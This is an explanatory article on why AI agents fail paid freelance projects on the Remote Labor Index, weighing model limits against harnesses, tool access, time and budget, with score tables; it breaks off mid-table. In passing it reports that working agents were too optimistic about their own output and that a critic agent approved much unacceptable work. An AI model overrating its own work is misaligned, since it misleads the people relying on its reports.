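# Why AI Agents Fail Paid Projects: Model Limits, Harnesses and Tool Access

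## What could be at fault when an AI agent fails a paid project?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents on the kinds of projects that clients pay freelancers for, such as logos, floor plans, product animations and small web games. Agents fail most of them. The main evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks and a fixed scoring method) that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, built with Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent in the first tests produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By October 2026, the top figure on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking site, had reached 21.25%.

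Even the best agent still fails nearly four projects in five. The AI itself may not be good enough. It may also have had the wrong software, too little time or a badly written control program. Telling these causes apart requires knowing the parts of an agent and what each contributes to a job.

### A commission for earbud animations

One client in the benchmark wanted five short 3D animations to market a new earbud design. The animations had to show the silicone tips, a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery, the left and right markings, and the charging case. The agent receives five pictures and has to return the animations as video clips, along with 3D models of the earbuds and the case. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) put the freelancer's time at about 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5, released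 in August 2025, failed the job.

The model is the part of the agent that interprets the brief. It is a trained AI system that takes in text and images and chooses the next action. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed throughout the test. On its own, a model only turns input into output. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the program around it. The harness supplies the prompts, tools and memory, carries out the actions the model chooses, and holds the rules for retrying and stopping. Model and harness together make up the agent. The model has to work out the shape of the stem from a few pictures, but the harness determines whether all the pictures reach the model, and with what instructions. In the 2025 tests, the prompt told agents not to ask questions, so an agent that could not work out how the battery attached had to guess.

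An agent's memory also depends on its harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that a large language model (LLM), the kind of model inside these agents, retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness gives it again. On a long job, the record of past steps can exceed what the model can take in at once, and the harness may then cut or summarize it. If the last clip lacks the left and right markings, the model may have overlooked an instruction it had just received, or the harness may have trimmed that instruction away a hundred steps earlier, and the clip would look the same in both cases.

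Tool access covers the software, files, accounts and services that an agent is able and permitted to use. In 2025 it varied with the harness. Two commercial products, Manus and ChatGPT agent, came with their own harnesses. Some other models ran in OpenHands as command-line agents, which act by writing commands and code without seeing the screen. Mazeika and colleagues added image, speech and video generators to OpenHands and wrote a prompt urging the model to use them wherever a task called for it. Scale AI's harness allowed computer use, in which the model operates graphical programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing, on a Linux machine.

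The client for the earbuds project wanted a video and a 3D model. A video generator can produce a smooth clip, but not the 3D model. If the agent had access to a 3D program and used the generator anyway, the model chose badly, perhaps partly because of the prompt. If it had no suitable program, the fault lies in tool access. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a program for designing objects in 3D, do not run on Linux, so agents had to use less capable substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD. An agent that relies on Google's Veo video generator is also limited by Veo's weaknesses, including inaccurate lettering.

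The agent does all of its building in a sandbox, an isolated computer with its own installed software, time limit, hardware and network rules. The network rules determine whether the agent can download a program it lacks. The hardware matters because rendering, which means calculating every video frame from the 3D scene, is slow without a graphics processor. Sessions in Scale AI's harness ended after one hour by default. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes a later setup with up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor for tasks that need one. An agent that runs out of time during a render may hand over a truncated clip. The time limit is then probably at fault, unless the model wasted most of the session. A faster processor would not correct the earbud's proportions, because they come from the commands the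 model wrote.

A careful worker would now watch the clips. An agent can do this only if it has a program that opens them, a prompt or routine that gets it to look, and enough visual judgment to notice that the stem floats slightly off the bud. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mazeika and colleagues followed suggestions from early users and added an instruction to take screenshots of its files and inspect them. Setting up a model so that a test shows what it can do is called elicitation, and a setup that shows less is called under-elicitation. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had gone further and given each working agent a critic, a second agent that reviews the files as a demanding client would, because the working agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output. It is hard to say whether the resulting improvement should be credited to the harness or the model, because the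 review routine is part of the harness but the critic's judgment comes from a model.

The agent then hands over the deliverable, the file or set of files that counts as the finished work. Even if the work is good, minor faults can make the project fail at this stage. The files have to be in the right folder and in a format that the judges can open. An agent that leaves its 3D model among its scratch files has followed instructions badly. But the sandbox can also prevent an agent from saving its work correctly. The computer-use prompt of 2025 named a repair function for the agent to call if it got "Permission denied" errors while saving. A file missing for that reason suggests a fault in the sandbox, though a more resourceful model might have worked around it.

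Writers use these terms differently. Zhang and colleagues count the sandbox and the tool list as layers of the harness. The narrower meaning, which excludes both, is more useful for finding faults because a missing 3D program and a poor retry rule need different fixes.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The earbuds job is one of 240 projects, which span 23 of the 64 work categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Video, computer-aided design, graphic design, audio and architecture are among the largest groups. Scale AI says it chose freelance jobs because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief, price and deliverable. Most of the projects are past work that freelancers sold to the researchers. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The researchers publish ten projects and keep the other 230 private so that developers cannot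 train models on them.

The professionals reported that the projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The mean price was $633 and the median $200. The means are higher than the medians because a few jobs were very large, up to 450 hours and $22,500. Self-reported hours may be inaccurate, and 16% of the projects have no reported hours. Still, the average is close to what Mazeika and colleagues found in 275 completed jobs from a random sample of Upwork freelancers.

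Three human judges assess each project, and the majority decides. Each judge reads the brief, compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's, and grades it as worse and not acceptable to a reasonable client, as good and acceptable, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's deliverable gets one of the two higher grades. Detailed checklists worked poorly in early trials because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The judges also don't penalize an agent for minor flaws of a kind that the professional's version contains.

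The automation rate counts each project as a pass or a fail. Four good earbud clips and one broken one would probably fail, so the model or its equipment can improve without raising the rate. For that reason the researchers also compare agents in pairs and compute an Elo score, a rating like those used in chess. The professionals' work scores 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

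The judges do not seem to have been too harsh. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but when almost everything fails, even judges who choose at random will usually agree. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. The audits are stronger evidence. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that the judges had passed. Two of them also reviewed comparisons from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which the judges had wrongly preferred the professional. With a sample of that size, the true rate of such errors is unlikely to be above 5.8%.

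The benchmark's exclusions affect how widely its results apply. According to Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark excludes physical labor, direct contact with clients, and work whose results take a long time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded team projects and anything that judges could not view in a web browser. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which makes the automation rate lower than it would be in an unfiltered sample of freelance work.

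The lack of client contact is harder to weigh, because it spares agents the work of dealing with people but also denies them help that a freelancer could count on. A freelancer can ask how the battery attaches, or send a draft and get comments, and an agent in this test can do neither. Brand and Burnham make this criticism of the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. Scale Labs uses a separate benchmark, HiL-Bench, to test whether agents ask useful clarifying questions, so that skill does not count toward the automation rate.

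Brand and Burnham also note that much of the benchmark is multimedia work. A written report needs little more than a text editor, but an animation needs modeling software, a renderer and some way to watch the result. An agent could fail because any of these was set up incorrectly for the test.

### The competing explanations

The model itself may be unable to do the work. Mazeika and colleagues lean toward this explanation of the first results, tracing many failures to gaps in the models' skills. The main gap was an inability to check work and fix mistakes when checking required looking at a building from several sides or playing through a game. Successes were concentrated in text processing and image creation, where models were already strong. If this explanation is right, a model with better software and more time will still make mostly the same mistakes, and raising the automation rate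 will depend on better models.

The setup can also stop an agent from completing a project. Brand and Burnham suspect that the first round of tests failed to bring out some of the models' existing skill, because of the one-hour limit and the small amount of relevant software on the machines. If they are right, a model should do clearly better once someone equips it properly, even with its weights unchanged.

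A third position is that the effects of the model and the harness cannot be cleanly separated. A model cannot open a file without a harness, so nobody has ever observed one doing a project on its own. Zhang and colleagues argue that every score is the joint product of a model and a harness, and that the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a routine that forces an agent to check its work should help an overconfident model a good deal and a cautious one much less, so no single figure for the routine's benefit would apply to every model.

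Some people go further and call it artificial to separate the model from its setup, since companies always buy the two together. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment but not for comparisons between models, because a ranking of models is misleading if half the difference comes from programs it doesn't mention. Separating the two also helps with forecasting, since someone can install a missing program in an afternoon, while a skill the model lacks may have to wait for the next round of training.

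The explanations can all be true at once, for different projects or for the same one. For example, the earbuds agent might lack a good 3D program and also be unable to use one if it had it.

A statement about a model's capability is incomplete unless it specifies the setup and budget. The claim that "GPT-5 cannot make product animations" goes beyond what anyone has tested. The researchers observed only that GPT-5 did not make these particular animations in a particular harness, with certain tools and limits. A deliverable that passes honest judging shows that the model can do that job in at least one setup, while a failure shows only that this attempt did not succeed. A score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to a measurement of it.

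The statement should include the budget because an agent can improve its work by spending more, up to a point. It can render again or get another review from the critic, and the Center for AI Safety reports that its critic routine produces better deliverables with a larger budget. But half of these projects cost the client $200 or less, so an agent that needed $1,000 of computing to finish one would be capable of the work but too expensive to hire. Scale Labs lists a limit of $30 per project for the early tests. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, and $150 for Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable 5, so the automation rates from the two years reflect different budgets as well as different models.

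## Were the first Remote Labor Index tests a fair measure of the models?

In the tests that Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, every agent got the same briefs and was judged by the same rules, but the agents worked in three kinds of harness, with different tools and instructions. They scored between 0.8% and 2.5%. In its launch post, Scale AI concluded from the 97.5% failure rate that AI could not yet do complex professional work on its own, but did not discuss the setup as a possible cause.

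A fair test can mean one that treats competing models alike or one that lets each model do its best. Mazeika and colleagues wanted both, and wrote that they tuned prompts and supplied standardized tools to assess peak capabilities fairly. These aims can conflict, because a standard set of tools will suit some models better than others. Letting each model do its best matters more for estimating how much freelance work AI could do in 2025.

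### Three kinds of harness for six agents

Two of the six agents were finished products, Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The researchers gave them only the project files, a short prompt and a list of the file formats the judges could open. They collected most of the Manus work in June 2025 and the rest in September. Manus had the top score, and most of its work was done before GPT-5 came out in August.

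The researchers chose the harness for the other four agents. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supported computer use, so both ran in Scale AI's harness on remote Ubuntu Linux machines. They could also edit files directly and run commands there, which gave them most of the options of a command-line agent. xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, the command-line harness with generators for images, speech and video. Google's separate Gemini model for computer use struggled on the Ubuntu machines because Google had tuned it only for web browsers. GPT-5 ran in both harnesses, and the main results give its higher score.

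| Agent | Harness | Automation rate | Projects passed (of 240) | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Its own | 2.5% | 6 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | OpenHands | 2.1% | 5 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 2.1% | 5 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 1.7% | 4 | 437 |
| ChatGPT agent | Its own | 1.3% | 3 | 454 |
| GPT-5 | Computer use | 0.8% | 2 | 432 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 0.8% | 2 | 411 |

The project counts come from the more exact scores on Scale Labs' first leaderboard, such as 2.08% and 1.67%, which correspond to five and four of the 240 projects. Without the second GPT-5 run, the six agents passed 25 times in 1,440 attempts. Agents next to each other in the ranking differ by at most one project. Scale Labs printed "±0.00" beside each score, but that describes only these attempts at these 240 projects. For similar freelance work in general, six passes in 240 are consistent with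 a true pass rate of about 1% to 5%.

The six jobs that Manus passed also paid less than average. They had earned the original freelancers a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 paid for the whole set.

Published accounts disagree about which tools the agents had. Scale Labs wrote that all agents had the image, speech and video generators, but Mazeika and colleagues list these only for OpenHands in their appendix. If the appendix is right, Sonnet 4.5 had no dedicated image generator for a benchmark full of graphic work. The researchers' example of a successful Sonnet 4.5 project was a web visualization that required only code, whereas their example for Manus was a pair of Halloween advertisements for a food company, the kind of job that agents solve with an image generator.

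The time limit is also unclear. Mazeika and colleagues give the one-hour default only in their description of the computer-use harness. GPT-5's published score came from OpenHands, so Sonnet 4.5's is the only one of the six main scores with a documented one-hour limit. But Brand and Burnham describe the hour as a limit on the first-round models generally. Neither group reports how many sessions ran out of time.

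The $30 spending limit probably did not constrain the agents. The average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, about 8% of the limit, and no run went over it. Most agents must have stopped for some other reason, either because they treated the job as finished or because something in the setup ended the session.

### GPT-5 from the command line and with computer use

Mazeika and colleagues reported results in two harnesses only for GPT-5. This comparison is the closest the first round came to a harness ablation, which changes the harness but keeps the model and tasks the same. GPT-5 scored 1.7% with the command-line harness and 0.8% with the computer-use harness. The researchers took this as a sign that models could not yet take full advantage of computer-use environments.

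GPT-5 scored twice as high in the command-line harness as in the other, but it passed only four projects instead of two. Both runs covered the same 240 projects, so only those that GPT-5 passed in one harness and failed in the other are evidence of a difference between the harnesses. There were between two and six of these, depending on how many projects it passed in both. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance between 50% and 69% of the time.

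The Elo scores also show little difference between GPT-5's two setups, and they reflect more of the work because judges compared failed deliverables too, choosing the one closer to completion. GPT-5 scored 436.7 from the command line and 431.6 with computer use. A five-point lead means the command-line version would win about 50.7% of direct comparisons. Judges compared each pair of agents on a median of only 25 projects, so a few different verdicts could erase the lead. A very large difference in overall quality is therefore unlikely, but either version could still be modestly better.

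Even a clear gap between the two harnesses' scores would have been hard to interpret, because the harnesses had different prompts and, going by the appendix, different media generators and perhaps different time limits. Much of the computer-use prompt dealt with finding folders and fixing file permissions. An agent that passed more projects from the command line might have done so because it had a ready-made image generator, not because it avoided using a mouse.

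The Remote Labor Index results also don't show that harnesses hardly matter for GPT-5. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that changing the harness moved the same model's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. Such a difference would be hard to see on a benchmark where almost everything fails.

### The argument that the tests under-elicited the models

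In February 2026, Brand and Burnham argued that none of the harnesses suited a benchmark that asks for 3D models, Photoshop files and technical drawings. They criticized the short sessions, the sparse software on the Linux machines and the OpenHands prompt. The prompt pushed models so strongly toward the supplied generators that a video project became largely a test of Veo, even if the model could have built the animation in code with correct lettering.

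The argument has some general support. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why benchmarking is hard* named the Remote Labor Index as an example of agent tests in which the harness is becoming more important. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expected better results from harnesses built more closely around particular models, so they in effect accepted that their own left room for improvement.

The researchers had still made a real effort to equip the models. They added media generators to OpenHands, tried GPT-5 in two harnesses, and excluded the Gemini version that did not work in their environment. They told Sonnet 4.5 to inspect its files and also arranged for it to work with more than a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

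METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI systems, advises testers who have several versions of a harness to use the one that performs best or justify a narrower choice. It also advises them to sort the remaining failures by whether more elicitation could fix them. Mazeika and colleagues partly met the first standard, but they tried a second harness only for GPT-5. Nobody reported whether Sonnet 4.5 would have done better from the command line. In the computer-use harness, only Sonnet 4.5's prompt included the extra instruction to check finished work, although the researchers found that poor checking was one of the main weaknesses.

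The first Remote Labor Index tests did not meet the second standard. "Remote Labor Index" sorted about 400 evaluations by what was wrong with the deliverable, such as a corrupt file or low quality. Those categories are useful to a client, but they do not show whether a model failed because it could not draw or because it had no drawing program.

The same ambiguity affects a later explanation from Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher and co-author of the benchmark. In an interview with Dunham (2026) for *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, she said that scores were still below 5% after six months. She attributed this to reliability, since agents could finish parts of a project but rarely all of it. For example, an agent might produce an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. Her account describes the failures well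 but doesn't establish whether the model or the harness caused them. A model may get a dimension wrong because it misjudges space or because its harness never has it measure the result.

The results for Manus and ChatGPT agent are the best evidence that poor equipment alone does not explain the failures. The complaints about Scale AI's machines and the OpenHands prompt do not apply to these finished products, whose makers had strong commercial reasons to equip them well. Manus passed six projects and ChatGPT agent passed three, while the agents in the researchers' own setups passed between two and five. If poor equipment in those setups had been the main obstacle, the commercial products should have done much better. Manus did come first in both rankings despite its age, which may be partly due to a good harness, but a lead of one project is weak evidence for that. Both products were also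 general-purpose agents, and their harnesses were not built for 3D animation or architecture.

### What Opus 4.5 adds

Brand and Burnham also reported evidence against their own suspicion. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI told them that both organizations had since significantly upgraded their in-house harnesses, with more software preinstalled and a considerably longer time limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran with these upgrades and still scored only about 4%. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists the exact score as 3.75%, or nine of 240 projects.

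The nearest comparison for Opus 4.5 is Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, which passed five projects before the upgrades. Opus 4.5 passed nine, but it was a newer model in a better setup, and the effects of those two changes can't be separated. Chance may also account for some of the four extra passes. If Opus 4.5 was at least as capable as Sonnet 4.5, the upgrades alone probably added only a few. Nine passes in 240 projects fit a true pass rate of about 2% to 7%, and even at the top of that range, more than nine projects in ten would fail.

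This is good evidence against a strong version of the under-elicitation argument, in which the models of 2025 could already do a large share of the work and lacked only time and software. It is much weaker evidence against a milder version, because the upgrades addressed only some of the faults that Brand and Burnham had named. The machines still ran Linux. The sessions were described only as "considerably longer," with no figure given, and more time does not help an agent that submits its work early. Agents in the first round spent an average of $2.34 when they could have spent $30, which suggests that many of them submitted early. An agent that stops too soon may instead need something that makes it continue.

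The upgrades may also have improved dozens of deliverables without making them acceptable to a client. And the result for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence of how much the same upgrades would help later models. A 3D program is useless to a model that cannot tell from a screenshot whether two parts meet, but it may be very useful to a successor that can.

Brand and Burnham make the stronger case about what the first scores mean. The setup had faults that the researchers had not ruled out as causes of failure, so 2.5% was never a good estimate of the most that existing models could do. Scale AI went too far in treating its failure rate as a direct measure of AI capability. But Brand and Burnham did not show that the faults caused many of the failures, and the evidence they cite makes that unlikely. In a better-equipped test in late 2025, the same models would probably have scored in the single digits,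 perhaps two or three times the published result. That difference would matter to anyone extrapolating a growth rate from 2.5%, but it would have changed very little for an employer deciding in 2025 whether to hand whole projects to an agent.

The Center for AI Safety later wrote that it takes care that "a weak setup does not understate" what models can do. Running GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 again with the newer setup would show directly how much the first one had understated them, but on the July 2026 leaderboard both models still had their October 2025 scores. Generating 240 deliverables would cost about $560 at the original average, and more with longer sessions. Judging them would cost more than generating them. With three judges per project and 11.4 minutes per judgment, the average in the first round, a single rerun would need about 137 hours of trained people's time. Scale Labs says the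 cost of manual evaluation makes it difficult to test new agent setups often.

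## How much of the later rise came from better equipment?

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, has the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3%, or 99 of 240 projects. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% (51 projects), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% (50) and the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 17.9% (43). The Opus 5.5 score led the official leaderboard in October.

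About a year earlier, the top score was 2.5%. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) estimates that the top score has doubled roughly every three months, but cautions that this pace may not continue because the score has a ceiling. The testers also improved the equipment while the models were changing, so the rise in top scores doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

The July 2026 results offer the best chance of separating the effect of better equipment from that of better models, because the Center for AI Safety described the setup in detail. Anthropic's table gives no harness or budget for the newer scores and, for the method, refers readers to a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

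### The July scores

In July the Center for AI Safety reported automation rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17% in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for office work.

Fable 5's figure was initially 16.1%, and early news coverage still has that number. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the testers could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), attributes the interruption to export controls and adds that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6% (35 of 240), still far above Opus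 4.8's.

Anthropic later restored access to the model. The revised pass rate of 15.8% is consistent with 38 passes in 240 projects, so three of the last 22 probably passed. That is about the same rate as on the first 218, so the interruption barely changed the result.

| Agent | Harness | Automation rate | Projects passed (of 240) | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Upgraded in-house harness | 3.75% | 9 | 2–7% |
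| Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 | 2–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI, $50 cap | 6.25% | 15 | 4–10% |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, $50 cap | 8.33% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code, $150 cap | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| Fable 5.1 | Not in Anthropic's table | 17.9% | 43 | 14–23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not in Anthropic's table | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not in Anthropic's table | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
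| Fable 5.2 | Not in Anthropic's table | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate, so the last column gives a standard 95% interval for the pass rate on similar freelance work, treating the 240 projects as a random sample. The four scores between 15.8% and 21.3% are close enough that their order could be partly luck, but Fable 5.2's lead is much too large for its first place to be luck.

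### What changed along with the models

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety replaced the first round's mix of harnesses and ran each model in what it considered the strongest commercial harness for that model's family. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, both coding agents used by software developers. The testers mainly added a computer-use tool that lets the model take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot. A single agent could now write a script to build a 3D scene and then view it in the program's own window.

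The machines were Linux desktops with more than 30 applications for the kinds of work in the benchmark. An agent could use Blender, FreeCAD and OpenSCAD for 3D models and technical drawings, and GIMP, Inkscape and Scribus for graphics. It could edit video in Kdenlive, sound in Audacity and sheet music in MuseScore. Besides providing the 24-hour sessions and the graphics processor, the testers set every model to high reasoning effort, which makes it generate more intermediate text before it acts.

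The Center for AI Safety chose its spending caps, now $50 or $150 per project, so that agents would not reach them on too many tasks. It hasn't published how often agents reached the caps or what the average project cost.

Readers of the leaderboard could easily miss the change in equipment. Scale Labs ranks the July scores in the same list as those from 2025, and its July page still described the older harnesses and the $30 limit. In *Import AI 464*, an AI research newsletter, Jack Clark also presented the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% as an improvement in AI systems without mentioning the new equipment. The Center for AI Safety did mention the change, introducing the results as those of newer models "paired with stronger agent scaffolding."

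### The worker–critic loop

The Center for AI Safety singled out one addition as especially useful, a critic agent that reviews each deliverable before the human judges see it.

After the first agent, the worker, finishes a first version of the files, the critic opens them, takes screenshots, and checks the work against the brief. If it finds faults, the worker revises the files and the critic checks them again. This repeats until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out.

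With the loop, therefore, the worker no longer decides when to stop. Many agents in the first round had probably submitted their work too early. With a critic, a worker that would have stopped after an hour may have to continue for several more.

A critic can catch some faults more easily than others. Scale Labs found incomplete deliverables in 35.7% of the failures it analyzed from the first round and technical or file problems in 17.6%. In the earbuds job, a critic that counts the clips can detect that one is missing and have the worker render it. But 45.6% of the failures involved poor quality, such as drawings that looked like a child's. (A project could have more than one kind of fault.) A critic may detect that an earbud looks crude, but this helps only if the worker can model a better one. And to detect that the stem floats slightly off the bud, the critic needs the visual judgment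 that the worker lacked.

There is little evidence that the loop helps. The Center for AI Safety writes that it improves results "in practice," but has published no ablation that removes the critic. A good ablation would give the worker alone the same budget as the worker and critic together, since otherwise any difference in results could come from the extra spending rather than the criticism.

The published scores show that the critic approved a great deal of bad work. Opus 4.8 failed 220 of its 240 projects. If the spending cap had ended half of its runs, which is probably an overestimate because agents did not reach the cap on too many tasks, the other 120 would have ended because the critic approved the work, unless the 24-hour limit stopped some of them. Human judges accepted at most 20 of those deliverables, so the critic would have wrongly approved at least 100. An automated judge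 that the Center for AI Safety built for scoring was also far too generous to the new models. The loop may still have helped, since a critic can get a worker to fix some faults even if it misses others.

### What the scores reveal about models and equipment

Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects in the July setup, twice as many as Opus 4.6 had passed in Claude Cowork. Both the model and the setup had changed, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Chance could also have contributed. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur between 0.2% and 10% of the time, depending on how many projects both of them passed.

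The comparison between OpenAI's models has the same problem. Scale Labs lists GPT-5.2 twice, with six passes at a setting labeled "medium" and five at the default. GPT-5.5 had 15 passes in the July setup. The number of passes at least doubled for both companies when a newer model was tested in the new setup, which would be expected if the equipment helped all the models, but also if both companies had built better ones.

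The July scores put a rough upper limit on how much better equipment could have raised older models' scores. Sonnet 4.5, which passed five projects in the first round, is older and presumably weaker than Opus 4.8, so it probably would not have beaten Opus 4.8 in the same setup. If so, it would have passed no more than about 20 projects with the July equipment, including the critic. By the same reasoning, GPT-5, which passed four, would have passed no more than about 15. Even if chance lowered Opus 4.8's score, its true rate is unlikely to be above 13%. Better equipment might have doubled or tripled the 2025 scores, but it could not have brought them close to 41%.

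Earlier attempts to improve the equipment suggest that the real effect on those models was well below this ceiling. Opus 4.5 passed only nine projects with the first set of upgrades. Opus 4.6, a newer model in a commercial harness, passed ten. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, three successive versions of the commercial agent Manus passed six, six and seven. None of these changes made much difference, although the July setup went further than any of them.

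The change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence about the models, because both ran in Claude Code with the same additions. Fable 5 passed 38 projects, 18 more than Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance at most about one time in 40. The size of the true difference in pass rate is less certain and could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percentage points.

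Opus 4.8 had a spending cap of $50 and Fable 5 had one of $150, but this probably explains little of the gap between them. The lower cap could have hurt Opus 4.8 only on projects where it ran out of money. If that happened on one project in ten, or 24 projects, Opus 4.8 would have had to pass 18 of them with a larger budget to close the gap. An agent that passed only 8% of all its projects is very unlikely to have passed that many of the ones it spent the most on. Fable 5's tokens also cost more, so its cap did not allow three times as much work.

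A subtler difference may be the critic, the model that reviews the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety does not specify which model it used. If Fable 5 reviewed its own work, a better model was both doing the work and checking it, which made the same harness more effective. This would be a model–harness interaction, in which the harness's value depends on the model using it.

Such interactions make it impossible to state a single share for equipment. Passes rose by 28 projects, from 10 with Opus 4.6 to 38 with Fable 5. If, for example, the July setup doubled any model's passes compared with the setup before it, Opus 4.6 would have passed 20 projects with the new equipment, and Fable 5 would have passed 19 with the old. Equipment would then account for 10 of the 28 (36%) if it were upgraded before the model, or 19 (68%) if it were upgraded after, and both measurements would be correct.

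Better equipment could have about doubled Opus 4.6's score at most, unless Opus 4.8 was a weaker model or had bad luck, and the true effect could be as low as zero. Earlier upgrades achieved little, so equipment probably accounts for only some of the ten-pass gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, with the rest due to the model. Most of the 18-pass gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 probably also came from the model, though Fable 5 may have been able to use equipment that would not have helped earlier models.

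The largest rise came later, and less is known about it. Fable 5.2 passed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's table compares them in the same setup, nearly all of that is due to the new model. Reasoning effort doesn't seem to be the cause. Anthropic gives the other models' scores at their highest available setting but Fable 5.2's at "high," which apparently isn't its highest, since the same table has a coding score for it at a level above that. Lower prices might have played a small part. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1, with the price of a million input tokens falling from $10 to $8 and that of a million output tokens from $50 to $40. Any fixed dollar cap would therefore buy a quarter more tokens, which is far too little to explain more than twice as many accepted projects.

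Anthropic also advertises Fable 5.2 as a model that verifies its own work and directs other agents in a loop to improve the results. If the company's description is accurate, the model now does part of what the Center for AI Safety needed a critic for in July. A harness that forces an agent to check its files would then add less to Fable 5.2 than to Opus 4.8, and a method for splitting the credit between model and equipment would have to account for that difference.

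### The runs that nobody has published

Properly separating the effect of better models from that of better equipment would require testing an older model in the new setup and a newer model in the old one. Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 would suit this test because the testers ran Opus 4.5 before they adopted Claude Code.

| Projects passed (of 240) | Setup used for Opus 4.5 | July 2026 setup |
|---|---|---|
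| Opus 4.5 | 9 | No published run |
| Fable 5 | No published run | 38 |

The top right cell would show how much the new equipment helps an older model, and the bottom left would show how much a newer model depends on it. If Opus 4.5 gained two passes with the July setup and Fable 5 lost 20 without it, that would suggest the equipment mainly helps models that are good enough to use it.

Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale Labs appears to have published either run. The Center for AI Safety has promised only a more careful study of what happens as budgets grow. Without those runs, some low scores are hard to interpret. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, which could reflect either weak ability at this kind of work or a poorly suited harness, because the score predates the July setup and the Center for AI Safety names no harness for Google's models. The Decoder cites the score as evidence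 that progress does not follow release dates, since much older systems did better.

The expense is modest for organizations of this kind. Rerunning Opus 4.5 at the July cap of $50 per project would cost at most $12,000, and running Fable 5 under the old $30 limit at most $7,200, plus the cost of human judging. If there were money for only one run, Fable 5 in the older setup would be the better choice. Opus 4.8's score already limits what Opus 4.5 could plausibly achieve with better equipment, while Fable 5 without the critic, the extra software and the long sessions might pass almost as many projects as before or fewer than half.

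## How much does a score change when only the harness changes?

Nobody has run the same model in both the newer setup and other harnesses on the Remote Labor Index, but researchers have made such comparisons on other benchmarks. Some found no detectable difference, while in others the model passed nearly four times as many tasks in one harness as in another.

### Professional work in Agents' Last Exam

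The closest match to freelance projects is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 industry experts. The experts contributed projects they had completed at work, in fields from injection molding to music transcription. An agent works on a virtual computer with the necessary software installed, and a script usually compares its files with the expert's. Only full credit counts as a pass. One agent received partial credit and failed because its animation lasted four seconds, while the reference ran for 13.6 seconds.

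Sun and colleagues tested several models in more than one harness on 152 public tasks. Each harness had the same 14 tools for taking screenshots, clicking and typing, and the same five-hour limit per task. The harnesses differed in their prompts, other tools and how they handled long records of past steps. Switching between these harnesses is a narrower change than the July 2026 overhaul of the Remote Labor Index setup.

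| Model | Harness | Overall pass rate | Hardest tier: passes (of 38) | Hardest tier: average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
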